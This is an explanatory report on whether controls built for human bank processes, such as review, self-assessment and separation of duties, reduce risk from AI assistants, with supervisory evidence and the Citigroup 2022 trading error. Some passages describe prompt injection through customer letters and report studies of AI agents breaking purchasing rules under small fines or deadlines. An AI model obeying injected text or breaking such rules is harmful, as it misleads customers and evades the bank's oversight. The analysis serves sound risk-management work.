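# Whether controls built for human processes reduce risk from AI systems

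## How existing controls become a lower risk rating

Organizations usually rate the risk of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before using it, and the rating determines how much testing and supervision the system gets. Most already have some controls in place. A bank, for example, limits who can open a customer's file, has managers approve outgoing letters, trains its staff and writes policies for them. Organizations often take such controls into account and give the AI system a lower risk rating than it would get without them. But organizations designed these controls for human workers. Whether a control also reduces the risk from software that writes fluent text, sometimes gets facts wrong and produces thousands of documents a month has to be established with evidence, and the answer differs between controls.

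Where governance requirements scale with risk, a firm that can justify a low rating faces fewer approvals and less testing. ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms in Asia, asked Singapore's financial regulator to reserve its more intensive requirements for AI uses with significant impact, critical reliance or material consequences of failure.

### Risk before and after controls

The vocabulary comes largely from operational risk management. For a bank, operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. A control is any measure used to prevent, detect or correct an unwanted event. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk is what remains after accounting for them. An organization's discount is the amount by which it claims its controls reduce the risk.

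In a bank's self-assessment, a business unit rates its own risks and controls. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says in its guidelines chapter *Operational risk* (2026) that these assessments usually cover inherent risk, the effectiveness of the controls, and residual risk. The inherent and residual risk ratings both account for how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

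Controls can be preventive, detective or corrective. A preventive control stops an event from happening, such as a permission check that keeps an unauthorized clerk from releasing a payment. A detective control finds the event after it has happened, such as a nightly reconciliation that finds a mismatch between two ledgers. McGraw Hill's *Key Terms*, the glossary of an auditing textbook, defines a corrective control as one that remedies the problems detective controls find. The label depends on which event the bank is considering. An employee's review of a letter before it is sent is detective if the event is an error in the draft, but preventive if the event is the error reaching the customer.

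Many controls on a bank's list are human-oriented, meaning that their designers assumed a person would do the work. The traditional controls named by the Basel Committee include splitting a sensitive task between two people, setting out who may approve what, keeping staff trained, and requiring employees to take at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties.

Few self-assessments contain percentages. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Risk and Control Self Assessment*, a guide for practitioners, describes scales of three to five grades for probability and impact, and gives a sample three-grade scale for controls (substantial, adequate, requires improvement). On scales like these, a 2 is worse than a 1, but nobody can say by how much. So a unit that enters "high" for inherent risk, "substantial" for its controls and "low" for residual risk has made three judgments rather than a subtraction,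 and the third need not follow from the first two.

Inherent risk is the hardest of these to judge, because almost no process has ever run without controls and the rater has to imagine one that does. The Institute of Operational Risk considers residual risk easier, since a unit can check its estimate against its actual losses. For a newly installed AI system, inherent risk is the easier one to judge. The system has no loss history, but the bank can measure its raw error rate directly by sampling outputs before any employee has touched them and counting the false ones.

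### A control on paper and a control that works

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, requires auditors of public companies to assess a control's design and operation separately under *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting. A control's design is effective if the control would do its job when operated as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. Its operation is effective if people actually operate it that way. Both assessments go beyond checking that the control exists.

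A bank might require an employee to approve every reply to a customer. This control exists once it is in the procedures manual. It is poorly designed if the employee sees only the draft and not the account record, because the employee can't tell whether a fee in the draft is correct. Showing the record alongside the draft makes the design sound, but the control can still fail in operation if the queue is long and the employee approves replies without reading them.

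The PCAOB ranks tests of a control from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching it, inspecting the documents it produces, and performing it again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. For the reply rule, the document would be an approval log, but a log of 10,000 approvals shows only that reviewers clicked "approve" 10,000 times. To learn how many false statements the reviewers missed, someone has to check approved replies against the accounts a second time.

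Even a favorable audit result doesn't show how much a control reduces risk. The PCAOB accepts that a control may count as effective even if it sometimes deviates from its design, which is reasonable for an auditor who has to reach an opinion on the whole set of controls. But lowering a risk rating because of a control requires an estimate of its effectiveness, which here means the share of inherent risk it removes in practice. A control rated "effective" in an audit could remove 95% of that risk or 70%.

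### Who does the rating

Banks divide risk management among three lines of defence. In the Basel Committee's account, the business unit is the first line. It identifies its risks, sets up controls, assesses how well they work and reports the risk that remains. The second line is an independent risk function, which forms its own view of the same risks and controls and challenges the unit's ratings. The third line, internal audit, reviews what both have done. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) reissued its version of this model in July 2026. Internal audit is still the independent third line in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, and Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure did not change.

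Organizations often set the rating in a meeting. The Institute of Operational Risk recommends a workshop of six to eight people, including the manager who owns the risk, the owners of the relevant controls and an independent observer who speaks up only if the group seems to be rating too high or too low. Most organizations repeat this once a year. The risk function can compare departments' answers and query the outliers, but the managers own the ratings. The Institute concedes that the risk function may sometimes have to accept a slightly biased rating and flag it.

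So the unit that runs the process supplies the first number in the calculation, and when the assessment covers a new AI tool, that unit probably wants the tool. Self-assessments tend to be too positive, according to Coppola, Fantini and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Can Transform Risk Self-Assessments in Banking*, an article from the consultancy BCG.

### The arithmetic of a discount

A formula makes the claim behind a lower rating explicit:

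residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control effectiveness)

*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026), a paper on measuring the risk of AI in finance, uses this form for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. Effectiveness runs from 0, where the controls do nothing, to 1, where they remove the risk.

At a hypothetical bank, an AI assistant drafts 10,000 replies to customers each month. Two percent of the drafts, or 200, contain a material false statement, and each one that reaches a customer costs the bank $500 in refunds, complaints and staff time. The inherent risk, which is the loss the bank would face with no controls, is 200 × $500 = $100,000 a month.

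The bank uses human review, meaning that a person checks an AI output or approves an AI action before it takes effect. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, describes a very similar case, in which an AI assistant's draft customer emails occasionally contained unannounced product plans. The remedy included a rule that a person had to review every draft before it left the company. Suppose the invented bank rates its review as 90% effective. Then 20 false statements a month get through, the residual loss is $10,000, and the discount is $90,000.

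Everything now hangs on the 90%. The table shows what happens to the same bank if the true figure is something else.

| True effectiveness of the review | False statements that reach customers each month | Residual loss each month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | $5,000 |
| 90% | 20 | $10,000 |
| 80% | 40 | $20,000 |
| 60% | 80 | $40,000 |
| 0% | 200 | $100,000 |

If a review catches 80% of errors instead of 90%, the loss doubles, because residual risk depends on the share of errors missed, which rises from one in ten to one in five. The higher a control's rating, the more a small error in that rating changes the residual risk proportionally.

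Dixon proposes estimating a control's effectiveness from experience by dividing the number of incidents after the control by the number before it, then subtracting the result from one. If an approval step cuts unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, its effectiveness is 80%. The method needs two comparable periods, and someone has to notice the incidents. False statements can go unnoticed because a customer who believes one has no reason to complain. Suppose the review misses 40 of the 200 errors and customers report only half of those. The bank would count 20 incidents and calculate an effectiveness of 1 − 20/200, or 90%, when the true figure is 80%.

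### Four ways an AI system can fail

The assistant in the example is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. A bank's list of controls may or may not address the ways such programs fail.

The 200 false statements are hallucinations. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, the assistant tells a customer that she can repay her loan early without a fee, when her contract sets one. COSO advises organizations to treat outputs as claims that need validation, since a model can sound confident when it is wrong. The harm depends on the use. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) make this point in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a risk framework for AI agents from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. They observe that an organization might tolerate a hallucination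 in marketing copy but could never accept one in a legal setting.

Prompt injection is text that an adversary places in material a model reads, and that the model then follows as an instruction. A fraudster might write to the bank and include a passage meant for the assistant, which then drafts a reply confirming a change of payment details that the account holder never requested. A bank can sample drafts and find a hallucination rate of 2%, but sampling won't give it a stable rate for prompt injection, because that rate depends on how many people are attacking and how skilled they are. In a worked example of a web research agent, Khoo and colleagues score this risk at 4 out of 5 for impact and 5 out of 5 for likelihood. They also warn that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, so some residual risk remains even with the recommended controls in place.

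The third failure is persuasion of users, in which a model's output moves a person toward a belief or an action that the facts do not support. For example, an employee doubts a draft that waives a charge and asks the assistant about it. The assistant produces a confident, well-organized defense, and the employee gives way. This is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, but automation bias can occur without the machine producing an argument. COSO includes over-reliance on AI outputs among the risks that controls should address.

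Finally, the system may change. If a vendor replaces the model behind the assistant, replies about mortgages that were reliable in March could contain errors in April, even though nobody at the bank has changed anything. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to extract clauses from supplier contracts. An update to the vendor's text-recognition software made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring caught the problem, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours. But a quarterly check could leave such a fault undetected for up to three months, and an annual self-assessment could leave it undetected for longer.

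A single effectiveness figure for all four failures would hide any differences between them. The review that catches 90% of hallucinations may catch a far smaller share of replies that an attacker has shaped to look routine. Dixon allows for this with a version of the formula that gives each category of risk its own effectiveness and then adds up the results. But Dixon suggests weighting each category by its past losses, which works poorly for new technology because a type of failure that has not yet cost the bank anything gets a weight of zero.

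### The argument in five premises

An organization that lowers an AI system's rating because of its existing controls seldom writes out its reasoning. Written out, it looks like this:

1. The controls cover this AI system, as well as the human process it has joined.
2. The organization's ratings of those controls are accurate.
3. The controls act on the ways in which AI systems fail.
4. The controls keep working at the speed and volume at which the AI system produces output.
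5. Where the organization counts several controls, each is a separate layer that catches some of what the others miss.

If all five hold, residual risk is lower than inherent risk by the discount that the organization claims.

All five are empirical, but they need different kinds of investigation. Checking coverage mostly means tracing how the system is connected. A rule that limits which accounts each employee can open does not limit the assistant if the assistant reads the customer database through its own connection, and an engineer can check for that in an afternoon. Checking the accuracy of the ratings means comparing what the unit wrote down with later test results or losses.

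An assessor can partly determine whether a control acts on the way AI fails by reasoning about how the control works. For example, a rule about who may open a file cannot correct a false statement in a letter. Human review clearly could catch such a statement, but the assessor can only find out how often it does by measuring.

A control that works well on a small scale can fail when speed and volume increase. At three minutes a reply, reviewing the bank's 10,000 monthly replies takes 500 hours, roughly the working time of three full-time employees. If the assistant's output doubles and the number of staff stays the same, reviewers have 90 seconds for each reply. The risk register would still list the same control, but the 90% figure came from reviews that allowed three minutes per reply.

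The premise about separate layers matters only when an organization counts more than one control. Suppose the bank adds a second reviewer and rates that check as 50% effective. If the second reviewer catches half of the 20 false statements that the first one missed, 10 remain. But if both reviewers miss the same plausible statements, the number stays near 20.

If one premise is false, the argument can still support a smaller reduction in risk, because its conclusion is an amount. Suppose the bank overrated its review, which is only 60% effective. The residual loss is then $40,000, and the discount shrinks from $90,000 to $60,000, which is still a large reduction. If a control works against hallucination but not prompt injection, the bank keeps the discount only for hallucination. If two controls overlap completely, the bank can still count the better one. A control that does not cover the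 system, or does not act on the failure in question, contributes nothing, but this does not affect the discount from the other controls.

Overestimating a control's effectiveness can make the risk rating wrong even when the control does reduce risk. If the bank's "low" band ends at a loss of $25,000 a month, a review that is 60% effective cuts the monthly loss by $60,000 but leaves it at $40,000, which is too high for a "low" rating. How much evidence a bank should need before it claims a given reduction depends on what people will do with the rating. The Institute of Operational Risk warns that ineffective controls can create a false sense of security, and a control that is less effective than its rating can do the same. A bank that trusts its $10,000 estimate might let the assistant draft 20,000 replies a month. It would expect to lose $20,000 a month, but if the review is really 60% effective,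 it would lose $80,000.

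## How accurate banks' ratings of their own controls are

The argument for a lower risk rating assumes that an organization rates its controls accurately. Banks are a good place to test this because they rate their controls regularly and supervisors sometimes check the ratings. Supervisors have found overrated controls often enough that a bank shouldn't treat an untested rating as a measurement, though those checks don't measure how much the average bank overrates its controls. Most of the evidence predates generative AI, and it concerns computer failures, trading errors, misstated accounts and financial crime. It is indirectly relevant to AI systems because the units that produced those ratings will often rate the controls around a new AI tool.

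### What banks report to the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, sends them a questionnaire on information technology (IT) risk every year. According to the ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the SREP IT Risk Questionnaire*, published in 2020, each bank rates its exposure to five kinds of IT risk, such as security and outsourcing, and the maturity of its controls in ten categories. Scores run from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The bank also reports facts, including successful cyberattacks, hours of downtime, and critical audit findings left open for more than a year.

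Each bank then receives a letter comparing its results with the average for all supervised banks and the average for banks with a similar business model. The comparison can expose a bank whose results are out of line with the rest. But if most banks overrate their controls to the same degree, the average will also be too favorable.

Banks' factual answers are a better check on their self-ratings. For 2017, the typical score in every risk area was "medium", with no major incidents. Yet a significant number of the same banks ran critical processes on systems that were no longer supported. The ECB called the self-assessments rather optimistic. A year later it found them more cautious but still too optimistic in some areas, notably IT governance. They had become more cautious mainly in data quality and IT risk management, where supervisors had been paying the most attention. Banks may rate themselves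 more strictly when they expect someone to check.

The ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the 2020 SREP IT Risk Questionnaire* (2021) gives average scores for three years.

| Control category | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit of IT | 1.51 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| IT governance | 1.74 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| IT security management | 1.86 | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| Data quality management | 2.34 | 2.68 | 2.37 |
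| Average of all ten categories | 1.86 | 2.23 | 2.21 |

The controls of more than 100 banks are unlikely to have deteriorated that much in one year and then held steady. The ECB suggests that banks came to understand the questions better, and advises caution with the 2017 scores. The average score for exposure to risk rose even more, from 1.89 to 2.78. The ECB links this rise to banks' confusion about which risk to score. Until 2018, the scores had reflected residual risk, which remains after controls, instead of inherent risk, which exists before them. If a unit makes this mistake and then lowers its score to account for its controls, it counts those controls twice.

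Banks gave their best scores to internal audit. In 2019, 93% of them rated it 1 or 2, but only half had audited all their IT functions in the previous three years, and a fifth had audited less than 81% of them. A competent audit team that hasn't yet audited every function may deserve a 2, so the rating doesn't mean that the team has examined any particular control.

Many banks also give themselves the same score, so the scores are little help in telling which banks have stronger controls. For 2019, 83% of banks gave themselves a 2 for clear roles and separation of duties within IT, and 70% gave themselves a 2 for security reviews.

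In the 2018 data, banks with at least three board members who had IT expertise gave their own controls worse ratings than other banks gave theirs. Yet the ECB found that banks with more IT experts on the board reported fewer successful cyberattacks and less downtime, which suggests that the ratings were not comparable between banks. The following year, banks with at least three such directors took an average of 3 hours to detect a cyberattack, compared with 14 hours at other banks.

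One explanation is that people who understand a control see more of its flaws, so banks without that expertise overrate their controls. But the data can't rule out other explanations. The banks with expert boards also spent a larger share of their IT budgets on security, and every bank reported its own attacks, so any that were poor at noticing attacks may have underreported them. Whatever the cause, a rating of 2 doesn't mean the same thing at every bank.

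### When inspectors visit

The best evidence in favor of self-assessments is the ECB's comparison of banks' questionnaire answers with the findings of on-site inspections, where inspectors can look at the controls themselves. *IT and cybersecurity* (2023), an ECB newsletter article, reports that the two gave similar views of how well banks managed IT risk, and that both showed banks needed to improve. Banks had themselves reported gaps in basic controls such as access management and the timely patching of vulnerabilities, and they had consistently named data quality as their least mature area.

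The same article reports that the inspectors made 22 visits to banks in 11 countries between 2020 and 2023 and found cybersecurity deficiencies "more severe and widespread than expected". Many banks had incomplete crisis plans or did not regularly test recovery for all their critical applications. Some had installed monitoring software but only partly set up its rules for detecting attacks.

These findings are compatible, because a bank can know where its controls are weak and still underestimate how weak they are. Knowing the weak areas may be enough to decide where to spend next year's budget. But a discount depends on how large the weaknesses are, and their size surprised the inspectors. The comparison is loose, though, because the inspections concentrated on cybersecurity and covered far fewer banks than the questionnaire.

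The ECB still uses self-assessment. Its *IT Risk Questionnaire (ITRQ) Publication* (2026) asks banks to rate the maturity of their controls through closed questions. It also asks how many audit findings are overdue and what share of IT functions internal audit has not reviewed in three years. Supervisors can compare these figures with the ratings.

### What other supervisors found

The Basel Committee's earlier *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014) was based on the answers of 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions to 180 questions about their own practices. Nobody validated the answers on site. Most banks said they complied fully with the principle of three lines of defence, but the Committee concluded otherwise from their written comments. A few banks had given the independent risk function jobs that belonged to the business units, and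 many had no fully developed program for checking the quality of that function's work.

The review also found gaps in the rating process. Fewer than half of the banks had introduced self-assessments across the whole enterprise, and some assessments left out inherent risk, controls or residual risk. At a few banks, the operational risk function had no direct access to internal audit's findings, so it could not have noticed when a unit's rating contradicted an audit. Only about two thirds had fully built risk and control assessments into the approval of new products and initiatives, the stage at which a bank would now assess an AI assistant. Banks may well have improved in the 12 years since.

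*Half of large U.S. banks are failing on operational risk* (Levitt and Johnson, 2024) reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank supervisor, had rated 11 of the 22 large banks it oversees "insufficient" or "weak" at managing operational risk. The ratings are confidential, and the reporters relied on unnamed people familiar with them. The OCC did not comment. The banks' own ratings are not public either, so outsiders can't compare the two. But the figures are evidence that large, closely regulated banks can have weak controls.

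In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, reviewed how firms assess their exposure to financial crime. Its sample included building societies, wealth managers and electronic money firms. Some could not adequately explain how they were reducing the risks they had identified, and very few had documented any action resulting from their assessment. *FCA criticises how firms manage risks*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists the absence of any quantitative analysis among the regulator's examples of poor practice. The FCA judged the quality of the assessments and did not measure whether the control ratings in them were too high. Still, a firm that can't explain how a control reduces a risk has no basis for saying how much the control reduces it.

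### Companies that reported sound controls and then corrected their accounts

Company accounts offer a harder test, because errors in some of them eventually come to light. US law requires public companies to report whether their controls over financial reporting work and to disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error could get through. When a company later restates its accounts (corrects figures it has already published), researchers can check what it had said about its controls.

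In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose controls were known to have been weak at the time of the error. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while they were issuing the misstated accounts. The rest had reported effective controls, and their auditors had also missed the weakness or not reported it. The share of companies that reported a weakness fell over time.

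The share of favorable control reports that are wrong could be much lower than two thirds. If 50 of 1,000 companies have a weakness that leads to a restatement, then at Rice and Weber's rate, 16 of them disclose it and 34 report effective controls. If the other 950 have effective controls and say so, 34 of the 984 favorable reports, or about 3.5%, are wrong. The study can't show the actual share because it deliberately left out companies that had not restated.

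The share of favorable reports that are wrong could be higher than in this example, since some companies have weak controls that have not yet caused an error, or have caused one that nobody has found. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. In their sample, when controls were bad enough to let a serious error through, the official report usually disclosed no weakness. The reports rated controls only as effective or ineffective, so the study can't be used to tell whether a company that claims 90% effectiveness really has 60%.

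### Citigroup's trading error of May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader was using conventional trading software, and no language model was involved. In 2024 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, fined the company a combined £61.6 million. Their published notices show both how the controls performed and how Citigroup had rated them.

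The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order step by step. The order screen accepted a size either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each of which was worth about $7,700. Another field should then have displayed the order's total value, but its data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

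At 8:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them (soft blocks) but not the others (hard blocks). One soft block applied to the value of the whole order, but because market data was missing, its warning showed only that the value could not be found. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read even that. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest of the list, then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation box that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

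| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the system that executes trades | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by that system after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The automatic controls cancelled, rejected or suspended 94% of the order by value. The remaining 6% was still more than 400 times the size of the intended trade. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, and it lost $48 million.

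The monitoring teams did not stop the order. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed the work to a desk that usually monitored client orders. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none of them. When share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the error on a separate risk screen.

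A hard block on orders above a set total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk didn't get one until 11 days after the error.

Citigroup's internal auditors had been scoring the controls on its equities business for years, and the PRA published the results. In June 2018 the auditors gave the trader's business an "overall control effectiveness" of 79%, which had fallen to 61% by November 2020. In the 2018 audit they tested 19 controls and found four badly designed, so the 79% appears to be the share of controls that passed (15 of 19), not the share of risk that the controls removed. Such a score gives a minor control the same weight as a vital one and leaves out any control that the firm should have but doesn't.

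In August 2020, auditors reviewing other equities desks reported that nobody was monitoring how traders in the region overrode soft blocks, including in the order system later used in the May 2022 loss. They warned that erroneous orders might go through and disrupt the market. None of the issues they raised appeared in management's assessment of its own controls. That assessment was plainly too favorable, and an independent audit had shown this 21 months before the loss.

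Internal audit was not always right either. In November 2020 it reviewed the desk that would later let the 284 alerts pass, and judged the monitoring of alerts effective. That judgment may have been fair for an ordinary day, when the desk was watching its usual orders, but May 2 was a public holiday and the desk was covering for colleagues.

Management could also be frank about weak controls. When the PRA asked firms in 2020 to assess themselves against a list of 11 concerns about trading controls, Citigroup admitted weaknesses on all of them and drew up 59 remedial actions. The PRA still found that Citigroup had left out points the PRA had raised.

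### Why ratings come out too high

Incentives are one cause of inaccurate ratings. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they needed to raise outside capital, and more likely to disclose it if they had recently changed their auditors or management. A company looking for investors has a reason to appear well run, while a new manager can blame a weakness on their predecessor. A business unit that wants approval for an AI tool has a similar reason to rate its controls favorably. Someone who did not choose the tool and won't benefit from it would probably rate the same controls more strictly.

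Ratings are also inaccurate because people rate a control's design instead of its operation. Citigroup's warning box was meant to prevent oversized orders, but a trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. The PRA describes a clearer case elsewhere in Citigroup's business, where traders needed a committee's approval to change certain limits in a system for quoting prices. Anyone who rated this control from the policy document would have rated it highly, but over about 14 months traders made roughly 985 changes without approval, and they didn't know the rule existed.

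Ratings also go wrong when banks test the parts of a process but not the whole. Citigroup tested its trading algorithms one system at a time and never followed an order through all the systems. Doing so could have exposed gaps between them. The invented bank would make the same mistake if it confirmed that the assistant produces drafts, the queue delivers them and reviewers record their decisions, but never checked whether an approved reply is true.

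Using AI to write the self-assessment would not remove these causes. A language model could help by comparing each rating with audit findings and loss records and flagging contradictions, as someone might have done with Citigroup's 2020 audit. But if the bank gives it only the procedures manual, the model can assess only the design of the controls, and it will repeat the same mistake. It also can't supply a control's catch rate if nobody has measured it.

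### Past losses as a check on ratings

Banks can check their control ratings against the records they already keep of what has gone wrong. In the Basel Committee's 2014 review, one bank said it used its loss data to judge whether it had rated a risk or control improperly. If a unit rates a control "substantial" but keeps having the losses that control should prevent, the rating is probably wrong.

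A clean record is weaker evidence, because past losses can be a poor guide to how large a loss a control will allow next. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in a trading incident in May 2018 and a minor sum in another in November 2020. In May 2022, it lost almost 18 times as much as in 2018.

The causes of the earlier incidents were more informative. In the November 2020 case, a trader closed a pop-up warning and sent the order anyway, later explaining that traders saw that warning frequently. The loss was small, but the incident showed that traders had learned to click through warnings. A bank can learn from such cases only if it records near misses as well as losses. The Basel Committee found that only a few banks collected and analyzed all their operational risk events.

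Sometimes a bank has no recorded problems because the control that should have detected them is broken. In May 2021 a software fault at Citigroup switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the system generated more than a million of them at about 600 a second. The firm's risk monitors did not notice because the disabled check sent no notifications, and it was the stock exchange that spotted the problem.

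The invented bank has no loss history for its AI assistant, and its record of complaints from when employees wrote the replies can't show how many of the assistant's errors its reviewers would catch. That record reflects the errors employees made and how well the same reviewers caught them.

### What an inflated rating costs

If the invented bank's review catches 60% of false statements instead of the rated 90%, 80 get through each month and the residual loss is $40,000 instead of the $10,000 the bank expects. None of the studies above shows that a 30-point gap is typical, but they do show that a bank can't rule one out from the rating alone.

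When a bank is unsure about a high rating, its losses could also exceed its estimate by much more than they could fall below it. With a 90% rating, the bank would lose $10,000 a month less than it estimated if the review were perfect, but $90,000 more if the review were useless. So a bank that is unsure about its 90% rating should expect to lose more than $10,000 a month, even if 90% is its best guess. Suppose it considers 95%, 90% and 60% equally likely. Then 10, 20 or 80 false statements would reach customers each month, an average of about 37, and the expected loss would be about $18,300, nearly double the residual risk at 90%. The bank can reduce its uncertainty by testing the review, for example by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

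## What controls for people assume about the worker

A bank can test its controls honestly and rate them accurately, yet misjudge how well they would work on an AI system, because it tested them on employees. A disciplinary code or a second signature works partly because of what employees are like, and nobody needed to write that down while every worker was a person. Customer-facing controls have the same gap. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

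### Six assumptions about the worker

Six assumptions matter most for a language model. It fully meets none of them, although a bank can partly restore two by other means.

Employees follow a code of conduct partly because they fear losing a bonus, their job or their reputation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that penalties have little effect on AI agents, which do not by default value money or freedom. Penalties may also address the wrong problem. They can discourage an executive from acting on selfish motives, but they can't give an AI agent the competence it lacks when it misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

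In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten AI agents in a simulated town where they could steal from and attack one another. In one study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and offenders received a sanction if the report was proven. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its instructions were to create conflict, so the results are evidence more about badly instructed agents than about agents in general. The researchers had also helped design the enforcement system they tested.

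A model can still react to a penalty as information. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing agent under a rule requiring environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated the rule alone, but only 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. That fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so the two choices would have cost the same even if an audit were certain. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, the model again complied every time. Five of the 12 models always complied with or without the small fine.

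Sanctions can still influence the people who work with an AI system. COSO advises organizations to set consequences for employees who misuse AI or oversee it negligently.

Many detective controls depend on the worker being slow. A clerk writes perhaps 40 letters a day, so a supervisor who reads some of them each evening can catch a misunderstanding about fees before it reaches many customers. The invented bank's assistant drafts about 500 each working day, and the same misunderstanding could affect every relevant draft by evening. COSO warns that automation scales errors along with output. This assumption is the easiest to make true again, since the bank can limit how many drafts the software releases each hour, though it would lose some of the software's speed.

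A manager who skims letters before they go out looks for signs of trouble, such as a blank field, a muddled sentence or a figure with too many zeros. Careless people often leave such signs, but language models often make mistakes without them. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) attributes this to training, which favors plausible text over a reliable indication of uncertainty. As a result, an answer can look confident and coherent while containing a compliance violation. People make plausible mistakes too, so the difference is one of degree.

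A second employee's check is valuable because two people seldom make the same mistake on the same case. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, and different models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier research the paper cites. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

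Banks test staff periodically, assuming that someone who knows the mortgage rules in January will still know them in June. That assumption can fail for a language model when the vendor updates it or the bank edits its instructions or source documents. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, a paper in the Journal of Operational Risk, argues that the variability of generative AI undermines the one-time validation and periodic review that older bank guidance relies on. Even an unchanged model can perform differently when a request is reworded. In one of Okamoto and colleagues' tests, mentioning an urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all 12 models. Deadlines affect people too, but a bank that tested the purchasing agent only on requests without urgent deadlines would have missed this drop in compliance.

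Finally, rules about who may authorize what depend on workers knowing whose instructions count. A bank clerk who opens a customer's letter reading "your manager has approved this change" knows that this is the customer's claim, not the manager's order. A language model cannot reliably make this distinction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the bank's instructions and the contents of a letter, so it may follow instructions written in the letter, an attack called prompt injection. Developers can make such attacks harder, but David C doubts that they will ever remove the weakness completely.

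### Is AI "close enough" to something banks already control?

Michael Hsu, who led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, makes a broader argument in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Banks have separate processes for controlling models, software and services bought from vendors. Hsu thinks it is a category error to assume that generative AI is "close enough" to any of these to fit the existing process. He lists five properties that set it apart:

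- Input flexibility: users can instruct it in ordinary language, which also gives attackers more ways to misuse it.
- Black box architecture: its internal workings are extremely hard to interpret, so errors are harder to fix.
- Emergent behavior: it produces outputs well beyond what anyone explicitly programmed, including hallucinations.
- Execution capabilities: it can take actions through other software, sometimes with little human oversight.
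- Third-party dependencies: banks rely heavily on outside companies for the underlying models.

ChatGPT is a model that calculates outputs, software that performs tasks, and a service supplied by a vendor. A bank that treats it only as a model overlooks the risks it poses as software and as a vendor's service. Even a bank that applies its processes for all three could miss the risks particular to AI. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US banks, writes in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that its industry has largely managed AI under the processes for models and outside vendors.

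Hsu compares the danger to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when investors and regulators treated very different securities as equally safe because they all had AAA ratings. He argues that such errors tend to stay hidden until it is too late.

His argument is a good reason not to carry a control rating over to AI just because AI resembles something familiar, but it doesn't show that any particular control fails. A difference matters only if the control depends on what differs. The black box is a serious problem for a validator who has to explain how a model reached its answer, but it doesn't affect a payment system that rejects transfers above a set amount.

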